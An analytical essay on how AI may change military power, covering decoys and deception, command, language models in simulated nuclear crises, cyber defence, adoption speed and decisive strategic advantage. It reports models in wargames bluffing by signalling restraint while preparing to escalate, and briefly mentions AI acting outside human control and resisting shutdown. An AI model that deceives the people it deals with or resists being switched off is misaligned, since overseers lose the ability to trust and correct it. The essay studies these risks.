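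A RAND paper argues that the fog of war will probably persist and may thicken, because the side that is hiding can use AI too. It describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", software that would plan and manage deception. According to ScienceBlog, such a system could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite is overhead and generate fake radio traffic. It might even reveal some real forces if that would confuse the enemy more. Armies have done all of this before, but haphazardly. The phantom armies that misled Germany before D-Day, for example, owed much to talented amateurs. With AI, a headquarters could run deception continuously and calculate how to cause the most confusion with the decoys, fuel and radio time available.

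Decoys could defeat even a good sensor. Suppose an army has 20 missile launchers and puts out 180 decoys. The enemy's software correctly flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the decoys. Only 18 of the 36 flagged targets are real, so half the missiles fired at them are wasted. If the army doubles its decoys to 360, only a third of the flagged targets are real. If the enemy then improves its software so that it wrongly flags only 1 percent of the decoys, about five in six flagged targets are real. The outcome depends on whether it costs more to improve the decoys or to distinguish them from real launchers, and neither side has a permanent advantage.

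The RAND paper also makes a mathematical argument. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the cases grow, and most experts believe none exists. If three radars each detect the same ten objects, software has to work out which blips belong together, and there are about 13 trillion ways to match them. Ten convincing decoys would raise that to a number with 37 digits.

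This argument is weaker than it sounds. "NP-hard" describes the worst cases, and software routinely finds good answers to NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, without finding the perfect one. A missile crew also needs only a good answer. A clever opponent would try to create the worst cases on purpose, which is presumably what RAND has in mind, but physics and budgets limit how hard decoys can make the problem.

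Missing information is a more serious obstacle. If a decoy looks the same as a launcher to every sensor the enemy has, no amount of computing will tell them apart. The finder needs a new kind of sensor, a closer look or more time. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that most of AI's impressive uses so far come from commerce, which has plenty of data, whereas war is full of uncertainty. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* uses the phrase "find and fool" to mean that AI is faster and better than people at picking objects out of clutter, but opponents can trick it.

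People can also corrupt the data without meaning to. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate how likely a surprise American attack was. Its inputs included the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Because the KGB rewarded its officers for sending in reports, much of what they sent was worthless. Scharre adds that an AI warning system can't be tested on real cases the way a self-driving car can be tested on real roads, because nobody has a set of real nuclear surprise attacks to test it on.

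Transparency and deception can both increase. AI will probably make large preparations harder to conceal, but leave it uncertain whether small, mobile targets can be found. An army massing on a border for months has to deceive many sensors the whole time, and its trains and field hospitals give it away. A single launcher only needs to stay hidden for the hour before it fires. The most dangerous version of this problem is whether AI could find a rival's nuclear missiles.

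Deception also creates a risk that a government will mistake a feint for a real attack and respond to it. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026), American officials say that the information environment is already much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse.

### Centralised against decentralised command

RAND researchers think armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. They don't expect one headquarters to direct the whole war, though AI that could take in every report from the front might make that possible, or every drone to decide for itself, though it could if it carried a capable model.

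Their reason is that commanders lack information more than they lack brainpower. Suppose a company is ordered to cross a river. Its captain can see that the bridge has collapsed and the far bank is muddy, while division headquarters knows that another unit has found a ford and that ammunition will run short tomorrow. To decide everything centrally, headquarters would need the captain's knowledge in time to use it, but the captain may have a jammed radio or may not realise that the mud matters. Better AI helps each of them reason about what they know, but the captain still sees things that headquarters doesn't. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) treats this difference in knowledge as a defining feature of mission command rather than a flaw. It proposes using AI to condense reports on their way up and turn them into short, usable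 guidance on the way back down.

Scharre instead attributes military hierarchy to the limits of human thinking. No general can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, so armies group them into squads, platoons and companies. On this view, a swarm without those limits could do without a hierarchy. He compares a swarm to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which people would struggle to play but robots could coordinate.

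The two accounts disagree about what would happen if communications were perfect. Scharre's swarm could then share everything its members saw, so no knowledge would stay local. In a war against a capable enemy, the links will be poor, because jamming them is one of the first things either side will try. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, advised the Pentagon to stop seeking the information dominance it had over Iraq in 1991 and to learn to fight better than its rivals with degraded information. It thought this could give the United States an advantage, since Chinese and Russian command is highly centralised. A swarm might in practice coordinate closely over short distances and communicate with headquarters only occasionally, in which case headquarters would still be delegating decisions, but to software instead of a captain.

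The speed of combat also pushes militaries to automate. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes that shoot down incoming missiles when people would be too slow. Accidents have happened with such systems, including several friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot air defence batteries in 2003. Scharre expects that, over several decades, more of combat will move too fast for people, until commanders resemble coaches on a touchline who can change the plan but can't step into the play. He calls the point at which much of the battlefield moves too fast for people a "battlefield singularity".

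He worries about a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused in stock markets. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can call a halt for two armies. A force that keeps people in its decisions may also lose to one that doesn't, so neither side can safely slow down alone. This pressure to keep up is the strongest reason to doubt that mission command will survive in its present form, and it has little to do with who has the best information.

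### Language models in simulated crises

Language models also affect command by suggesting what to do. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 had the task of building courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still shape the options those people see. Researchers have therefore begun testing models in simulated crises.

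In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

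No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, models reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. The models also bluffed, signalling restraint while preparing to escalate.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game it played against the other models, but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. A tester who had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games might have called it passive, and would have missed how ready it was to use nuclear weapons as a deadline approached.

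Payne's games can't show how often a model would escalate in a real crisis. Each model played only 12 games against the others. The states were fictional, the rules produced a winner every time, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. The models were also playing to win against each other rather than advising anyone.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave up the back-and-forth of a game to collect many more responses. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 380,560 responses.

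In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM, though nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 percent, a pattern that an average aggression score would have hidden.

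The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked a model once would often have got a different recommendation by asking again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models.

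It is hard to say whether 8 or 23 percent is too high, because the scenarios have no correct answers. Nuclear threats might be sensible in some of them, and so might giving different countries different advice. Jensen and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because planners also give decision-makers several courses of action to compare, but they did not mean the format to reproduce how people use language models or should use them. A comparison with people would help. They cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but it had no nuclear options. They also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

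Newer models have replaced most of those in both experiments, so the exact rates are out of date. The models' sensitivity to deadlines, wording and chance is the more useful finding, because it shows a military what to test before relying on any model's advice. If a recommendation changes when someone reorders the options, the commander ought to know that before acting on it.

### Cyber offence against cyber defence

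Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations. These operations already take place inside computers, at machine speed, and need no fuel or shipping. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists offensive cyber operations among the jobs militaries will give AI agents over the next few years.

Cyber attackers start with an advantage because they need only one usable flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. AI systems now find serious flaws in widely used software, which could add to that advantage. But RAND researchers think AI could start to reverse the imbalance, because developers can use the same abilities before they release a program. If AI writes cleaner code and checks it thoroughly, fewer flaws will remain.

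How much this helps also depends on the attackers' progress. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If AI removes 90 of the flaws before release, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40 percent. But if AI also raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 20 percent, the overall chance goes back up to 89 percent. If only one flaw were left, it would be 20 percent. Defenders therefore gain little unless they remove nearly all of their flaws, so the RAND argument works best for software that developers can write from scratch and check completely.

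Much of the software that militaries depend on is harder to fix than a cloud service, which a company can rewrite and update overnight. A navy may run a ship's control system for decades, on code whose programmers have retired, and can't take the ship out of service whenever someone finds a bug. AI that finds a flaw in such a system helps an attacker immediately, but helps the defender only after someone has written, tested and installed a repair. Long (2017) argued that the balance between cyber offence and defence varies with the target, and AI seems likely to increase that variation.

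Cyberattacks may also become harder to contain. Scharre's example is Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet in several variants. Police, intelligence agencies and companies formed a task force against it, and they faced a new variant only when a person had written one. Malware that could study a network and rewrite itself would take away the time defenders had between variants. Scharre described this to Rodriguez as a possibility rather than something defenders already face.

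The RAND paper acknowledges that AI defences carry their own danger. A program that monitors a whole network for intruders needs access to all of it, so an enemy who takes control of the program gets that access too. Defenders can limit what the program may change without human approval, but each approval takes time, which an automated attacker would use to spread.

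## How does AI differ from earlier military technologies?

Most military inventions do one kind of job. A submarine sinks ships from underwater, and a stealth coating hides an aircraft from radar. AI could affect aircraft numbers, decoys, command and cyber defence, and civilians also use it in offices and factories. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) therefore group AI with electricity rather than with weapons. They expect armed forces to take decades to get most of the benefit.

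### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. Such technologies keep improving for a long time and spread across industries and kinds of use. Screws don't qualify because nearly every industry uses them, but only to fasten things together. General-purpose technologies also make other technologies more useful, often only after people redesign those technologies around them. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains in productivity came later, when they gave each machine its own motor.

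Ding and Dafoe apply this idea to armed forces and call the result a general-purpose military transformation. They expect its effects to be broad, since many modest improvements in signalling, supply and gunnery can together matter more than any one weapon. Some effects are indirect, because the technology also makes the factories that supply the army more productive. The largest effects come late, after militaries have retrained people, reorganised units and waited for the other inventions they need.

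Aircraft fall short of this standard. They kept improving and made bombing far more effective, but an aircraft engine has few kinds of use. Nuclear fission has fewer still, although nuclear weapons changed strategy in ways nobody foresaw. Ding and Dafoe admit the boundary is fuzzy, and some scholars think aircraft meet the standard.

Their most important claim about the balance of power is the "industrial dependency hypothesis". Civilians find many more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so most of the skill and investment goes to civilian industry. A military that can draw on a strong civilian industry should gain more than its rivals, because the same engineers can help it with one new use after another.

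### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe test the theory on electricity, beginning with the practical generators of the 1870s. Many people then expected electric super-weapons. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In the 1930s, the British Air Ministry still feared a rumoured German death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought a death ray unlikely and instead worked on using radio waves to detect objects, which led to radar.

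Most of the real uses of electricity were less dramatic. In the Franco-Prussian War, the French used searchlights to reveal the army besieging Paris. Electric firing let one officer fire all of a ship's guns together, and by 1914 about half of the British battlefleet could do this. Radio mattered more than almost anyone had predicted. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had championed electricity since the 1880s, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their transmissions, and according to one naval history, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in the submarines' defeat.

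Electricity's indirect effects came through factories. Electric motors supplied slightly less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. This made mass production possible, and armies bought the goods. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. These figures overstate electricity's effect, because the first is a stock of aircraft and the second is a year's output, and because wartime budgets would have expanded production anyway. Electricity probably made the expansion faster and cheaper, but Ding and Dafoe do not isolate its contribution.

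Militaries adopted radio slowly and unevenly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Air forces took longer, and Germany's did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armies also had to find people to maintain their equipment. By May 1945, the British corps that maintained electrical equipment had 158,000 officers and men.

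### Why Russia fell behind Britain

Before the First World War, Russia was a first-rank power whose army wanted to electrify. The army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. Russia also had early successes. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 its forces jammed Japanese naval radio, the first use of electronic warfare.

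These successes did not spread. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt radio messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia's weak electrical industry imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make them when the war cut off supplies. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

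Russia was also poorer than Britain in general, but Ding and Dafoe's comparison with submarines suggests that this was not the whole problem. Submarines appeared in the same period as electrification and disrupted naval warfare at least as much, but were not a general-purpose technology. Russia nearly kept up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric ones before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. If general backwardness were the only cause, they should have lagged as badly as the telephones. Ding and Dafoe argue that a submarine fleet needs a fairly small group of specialists, whereas electrification needs skilled people nearly everywhere.

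The comparison is clever, but it rests on two countries. Russia's submarines also depended on German engines, so industrial weakness hurt them too, and the defeat at Tannenberg had causes other than telephones. The case gives good support to the narrower claim that an army can excel at one use of a general-purpose technology and still fail at the rest.

### AI compared with nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers

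In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) also describes AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile. He puts more weight on how the military organises itself. In his "adoption capacity" theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it led the world in battleships, it used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields.

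Horowitz therefore expected militaries to accept software that sorts drone footage, because it leaves everyone's rank and career intact, and to resist swarms that might replace fighter pilots. His predictions have largely been correct. Maven spread through the US military, while the Replicator programme of 2023, which was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, produced only hundreds.

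The table compares AI with three earlier technologies.

| | Nuclear weapons | Aircraft | Computers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Companies, with military designs now largely separate | Companies, with early military money | Companies, mostly for civilian customers |
| How easily rivals copy it | With difficulty, even with stolen designs | Slowly for advanced models | Easily for software, slowly for chips | Easily for models, slowly for chips |
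| What outsiders can see | Tests and large plants | Factories, airfields and aircraft | Machines, but not what the programs do | Data centres, but not what the models can do |
| What production needs | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Factories, engines and trained crews | Chips and programmers | Chips, electricity, data and people to fit models to each job |
| Whether one breakthrough is enough | Nearly, since a few bombs can deter | No | No | Probably not, unless abilities jump suddenly |

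Spending explains much of the difference in the first row. Pruet and colleagues put private American investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, not counting much of the spending on data centres. The Pentagon's budget for all research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. Governments get a powerful technology without having to pay for it, but they can't keep it to themselves as they did with the atomic bomb.

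A company can copy an AI model without stealing it, and no comparable method exists for enriched uranium. In the June Foreign Affairs article *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre (2026) describes "adversarial distillation", in which a company uses a rival's model to train its own at a fraction of the cost. He says Chinese firms use it to make up for their limited access to advanced chips, and that their models are only a few months behind the leading American ones.

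Chips are harder to copy, and they have become more important since 2018, when Horowitz wrote that training an algorithm took a lot of hardware but running it took far less. Since late 2024, models have been able to give better answers by computing for longer before they reply, so a military that wants good answers for thousands of staff needs a lot of hardware every day. Two armies with the same model but different amounts of hardware could therefore get quite different amounts of work out of it.

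AI also makes military strength harder to judge from outside. A government can count a rival's ships and tanks, but as Scharre told Rodriguez, nobody knows whose swarming algorithm is better until the swarms fight. Computers already posed this problem, since satellites can't photograph software, and AI extends it to more of what an army can do.

Nuclear weapons remain the exception in the last row. A state that acquires a few bombs and a way to deliver them changes its military position at once, regardless of its civilian industry. A state with an excellent AI model still has to connect it to sensors, weapons and people. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI's abilities will grow gradually or in abrupt steps. An abrupt step would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

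### What may be new even among general-purpose technologies

AI does cognitive work, including planning, reasoning and some research, whereas electricity supplied power and computers carried out calculations that people had specified. Pruet and colleagues point out that the need for human scientists has always set the pace of military science and made it a little visible to others. If AI did much of the research inside a data centre, discovery could speed up and outsiders would see fewer signs of it.

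An AI model's skills can also be copied immediately, whereas Britain had to train its electricians one by one. Once a model can explain how to repair a generator, every unit with a connection and enough computing power can use it as an instructor the same day. This could ease the kind of shortage of skilled people that slowed electrification, at least for work done on a screen. A large quantity of output is not enough, though. Pruet and colleagues estimate that American AI chips could generate in a single day several times the text of all the books ever written, yet they judge that nobody has found a way to turn that much output into a basic change in national power.

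A third difference is that AI can help improve itself. Electricity powered the workshops that built better generators, but engineers still had to design the generators. AI companies now use their models to write software and help with experiments, so one generation of models can shorten the work on the next. Chips and electricity still limit the pace. If this feedback proves strong, a small lead in research could grow into a large one.

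The last difference is political, because AI could reduce rulers' need for other people's cooperation to use force. Earlier technologies did not remove that need. The Tsar had telephones and searchlights in 1917, but they did not help him when soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. Horowitz observes that autocracies have reason to want weapons that need fewer people, because they don't trust their own. Democracies may want them too, since machines put fewer soldiers at risk. Machines that could replace soldiers and police altogether would remove a check on anyone trying to seize power. This is still some way off, because even Ukraine's most advanced drones need at least one human pilot.

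### How fast will militaries adopt AI?

Ding and Dafoe measure AI's timeline from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They say that if AI takes as long as electricity did, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

This estimate depends on which technology and milestones one uses. Radio went from Hertz's laboratory to naval warfare in sixteen years, and the same delay for AI would end in the late 2020s. But electricity took about seventy years, from the generator of 1871 to the Second World War, by which time Ding and Dafoe judge that it had spread across a wide range of military uses. A delay that long would take AI into the 2080s. They also cite some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

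Research on the military, as well as the example of electricity, supports the case for a long wait. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews in the Pentagon, industry and Ukraine's armed forces to identify eight barriers: unsolved technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, fitting new tools into existing forces, and the human approvals that any use of force requires. As a warning, he notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

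A major war would lower some of these barriers quickly. Steckler expects political resistance to fade first and bureaucracy to speed up soon after, with military culture changing once old habits are clearly doing harm. Factories and training would take longer. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. An army that waits for a war before it adapts may therefore not finish in time.

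The strongest argument that militaries will adopt AI quickly is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. Current models are good at labelling data and writing software to connect databases, and they can also teach people to use AI. AI helps much less with a shortage of drone factories, and it can't make commanders give up authority. The US Navy was slow to adopt radio because its commanders were reluctant to do so.

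Maven is an example of one part of a military improving much faster than the rest. According to Steckler, its claimed fiftyfold gain in targeting speed was an increase from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. Strikes in Iran fell far short of 5,000 a day, so much of the extra capacity probably went unused, as it did in factories that bought an electric motor but kept the old belts. Steckler adds that the faster strikes brought no strategic success.

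Small, self-contained improvements can spread much faster. In Ukraine, one company sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone, and AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. For a $500 drone, a module with that effect would cut the cost per drone that reaches its target from about $3,300 to $1,100, including the module. Units can fit such a module to drones they already fly without developing a new doctrine.

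Adoption will therefore probably be quick where AI fits into existing jobs and equipment, and slow where it requires a different kind of force. The Pentagon's figures already fit this pattern, with well over a million chatbot users but few autonomous weapons. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares the US–China competition to a marathon of adoption rather than a sprint to AGI. Scharre thinks AI is spreading quickly but expects swarms to take several decades.

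### Whom does it favour?

Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that countries with large AI industries will keep or widen their lead. Scharre argues that cheap drones and AI are eroding America's lead. He thinks the United States and China are nearly equal in AI, and he expects every military and armed group to get tools like those the United States used in Iran.

Scharre's main evidence is the war with Iran. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft, and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote in June. At $35,000 each, the 4,400 drones would have cost about $154 million, roughly half the price of the one E-3 radar aircraft that Iran destroyed. One $4 million Patriot interceptor costs as much as 114 drones.

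The evidence supports the claim about cheap weapons better than the claim about AI. Missiles, not drones, destroyed the E-3 and hit five refuelling aircraft, and Scharre does not show that AI helped Iran carry out these strikes. The cost advantage could also shrink. The Merops interceptor, which uses AI to hunt drones, costs about $15,000. That is less than half of the $35,000 estimate for an Iranian drone, but about twice the lowest estimate of $7,000.

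Horowitz's 2018 article explains when each side would be right. If the most useful military AI is close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly, leads will be short, and armies will compete on numbers. If it is specialised, like software that coordinates a whole battle, rivals will find it hard to copy and the first to build it could keep an advantage. So far the models look commercial, but the data, secure networks and battle experience that make them useful to an army are more specialised.

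Some of the disagreement comes from not specifying which industry matters. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age and wants to deny China advanced chips, so he agrees, in effect, with Ding and Dafoe that industry matters. But an American lead in chips does not bring a lead in drones. Ukraine builds four million drones a year with an economy less than a hundredth the size of America's, and the Pentagon's plan for 340,000 by 2027 amounts to about a month of Ukrainian production. Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, so the industrial dependency hypothesis would favour China here, not the United States.

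They differ more over countries that have neither industry. Iran's position is similar to Russia's with its electric mines. A weaker state can master one or two applications and do serious damage, perhaps enough to deny a stronger enemy its aims, without being able to match that enemy's full range of capabilities. As the technology spreads, the gap in the ability to do harm can narrow much faster than the gap in overall military effectiveness.

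How quickly the United States and China adopt AI probably matters more than which country leads in models. Scharre thinks tighter controls might extend a three-month lead to 18 months. An army that took as long to adopt AI as the US Navy took to adopt radio would lose even that lead, because the delay would be about ten times as long.

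## Could a lead in AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

A three-month lead in AI would matter little if armed forces absorbed the technology as slowly as they absorbed radio. But if AI sped up military research enough, the leader could gain decades of progress before its rival caught up, and some analysts think this would let it dominate all other states. Their argument is coherent, but it holds only if every step goes quickly, and the later steps depend on test ranges, factories and trained people as well as software. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a state that had fallen far behind could still use them to destroy its enemy's cities.

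The strongest version of this idea is the "decisive strategic advantage" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. A state has one if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the state could keep this position indefinitely. A decisive military advantage is a lower standard, since a state could have one for only a year and without dominating the world.

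### The argument, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that whoever led in superintelligence would dominate everyone else. The argument has five steps: AI automates research, research speeds up, new weapons follow, industry builds them in large numbers, and rivals cannot catch up.

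AI research comes first because once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better AI means more and better researchers, who then improve the AI again. Proponents call this an intelligence explosion. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the process would keep going with a fixed number of chips if doubling research effort at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. Each doubling would then lead to another, until something else ran short. If doubling the effort produced only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, the next round would produce 0.7 of that, or 0.49, and so on. Counting the first one, the doublings would add up to about 3.3, so the AI workforce would in effect grow tenfold and then level off. Estimates from past research suggest that the true figure, 0.7 in this example, could be below one but has a good chance of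 being above it.

Aschenbrenner then imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons. They might fit a twentieth century's worth of military progress into less than ten years, a pace that would have taken armies from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that such a lead would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs and better tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very fast. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons,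 so its defeat is poor evidence about a state that has them.

The leader also has to build what its scientists design, and proponents expect it to do so through an "industrial explosion", in which robots staff the factories that make more robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour could pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot is as capable as a person and leaves out repairs and electricity. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

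The last step matters most, since a lead that rivals soon close gives the leader little time to use it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Forethought makes a similar argument about whole economies. If AI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, a larger economy may grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

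Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. Take two economies, one twice as large as the other. By the time the smaller one has grown by half, the larger one has tripled and is four times as large. By the time the smaller one has grown by about 80 percent, the larger one is 11 times as large.

Forethought finds one objection to this fairly convincing, which is that a country that is behind can steal or imitate technology that the leader had to invent. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying. Its government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, even though most of the world's factories, and therefore many of the new robots, would be abroad. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*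 replies that spying and copying happen at human speed, so they could not keep up with a country progressing at a hundred times the normal pace. This is a good reply for machines that engineers have to take apart and study, but a weaker one for AI itself, because a spy who steals the model weights also gets the automated researchers.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when a lead in AI grows and when it fades. Better technology helps a country deploy AI more widely, and wide deployment teaches its developers how to improve the technology. Rivals erode both the technology lead and the deployment lead by imitation. If hardware is plentiful and neither lead grows by itself, the gap widens when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two rates at which the leads would otherwise fade. In one scenario, the feedbacks are 0.9 each and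 the fade rates 0.2 each, so the products are 0.81 and 0.04, and the gap becomes enormous. In another, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and the fade rates 0.25 each, so the products are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the gap closes.

A country could therefore pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion. In a shorter article with the same title, Sytsma adds that a follower can match the leader's models and still lack its data centres and widespread use of AI. But the RAND report acknowledges that the feedback strengths have no empirical precedent, so the model can be used to identify the conditions a lasting lead would require, but not to determine whether they hold. The model also measures income, not military power, and a very rich country may still have no acceptable way to defeat a nuclear-armed one.

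### RAND's five national security problems

Mitre's testimony to the Senate separates the sudden "wonder weapon" from the "systemic shift", two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner combines. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a disabling first cyberattack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers one that would also shut down the enemy's command systems and outperform any system the enemy had. A state could use a wonder weapon during a lead of a few months, whereas a systemic shift would take years.

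A state that won the race would still face Mitre's other three problems. AI might act as a "malicious mentor", guiding people without expertise through making dangerous weapons. It might gain enough autonomy to act outside human control and even resist attempts to switch it off. The race might also cause instability, because governments could misjudge how close their rivals were to a breakthrough and attack too soon.

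In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A military lead over other states would do little to protect a country from them.

### How much could AI speed up weapons research?

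Suppose a state gets AI that speeds up research tenfold, and its rival gets the same AI six months later. In those six months, the leader does research that would have taken 60 months at the old pace, while the rival does six months' worth. The leader is then four and a half years ahead.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the work cannot go any faster, because it consists of things like sea trials and waiting for parts. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 37: 30 for the slow part and 7 for everything else. The overall speed-up is

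1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7

so the leader does about 16 months of work instead of 60, and ends up 10 months ahead. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. Better AI would add little, since even if it did the other 70 percent instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 3.3. The table shows how much work the leader would do in six months under different assumptions.

| Share of the work that AI cannot speed up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster |
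|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 600 months |
| 10 percent | 32 months | 55 months |
| 30 percent | 16 months | 20 months |
| 50 percent | 11 months | 12 months |

The comparison with the Gulf War holds only if AI speeds up almost all of the work. With a three-year head start and a speed-up of 2.7, the leader does about eight years of work while its rival does three. That puts it five years ahead, well short of the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. With the full tenfold speed-up, it would be 27 years ahead.

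The leader would also have little time to use its advantage. Once the rival has the same AI, it can do the missing 54 months of work in less than six, even without copying the leader's work. The leader will have advanced further by then, but the rival will have what the leader had when its head start ended. A decisive advantage therefore requires the leader to act within those months or stop the rival from getting comparable AI.

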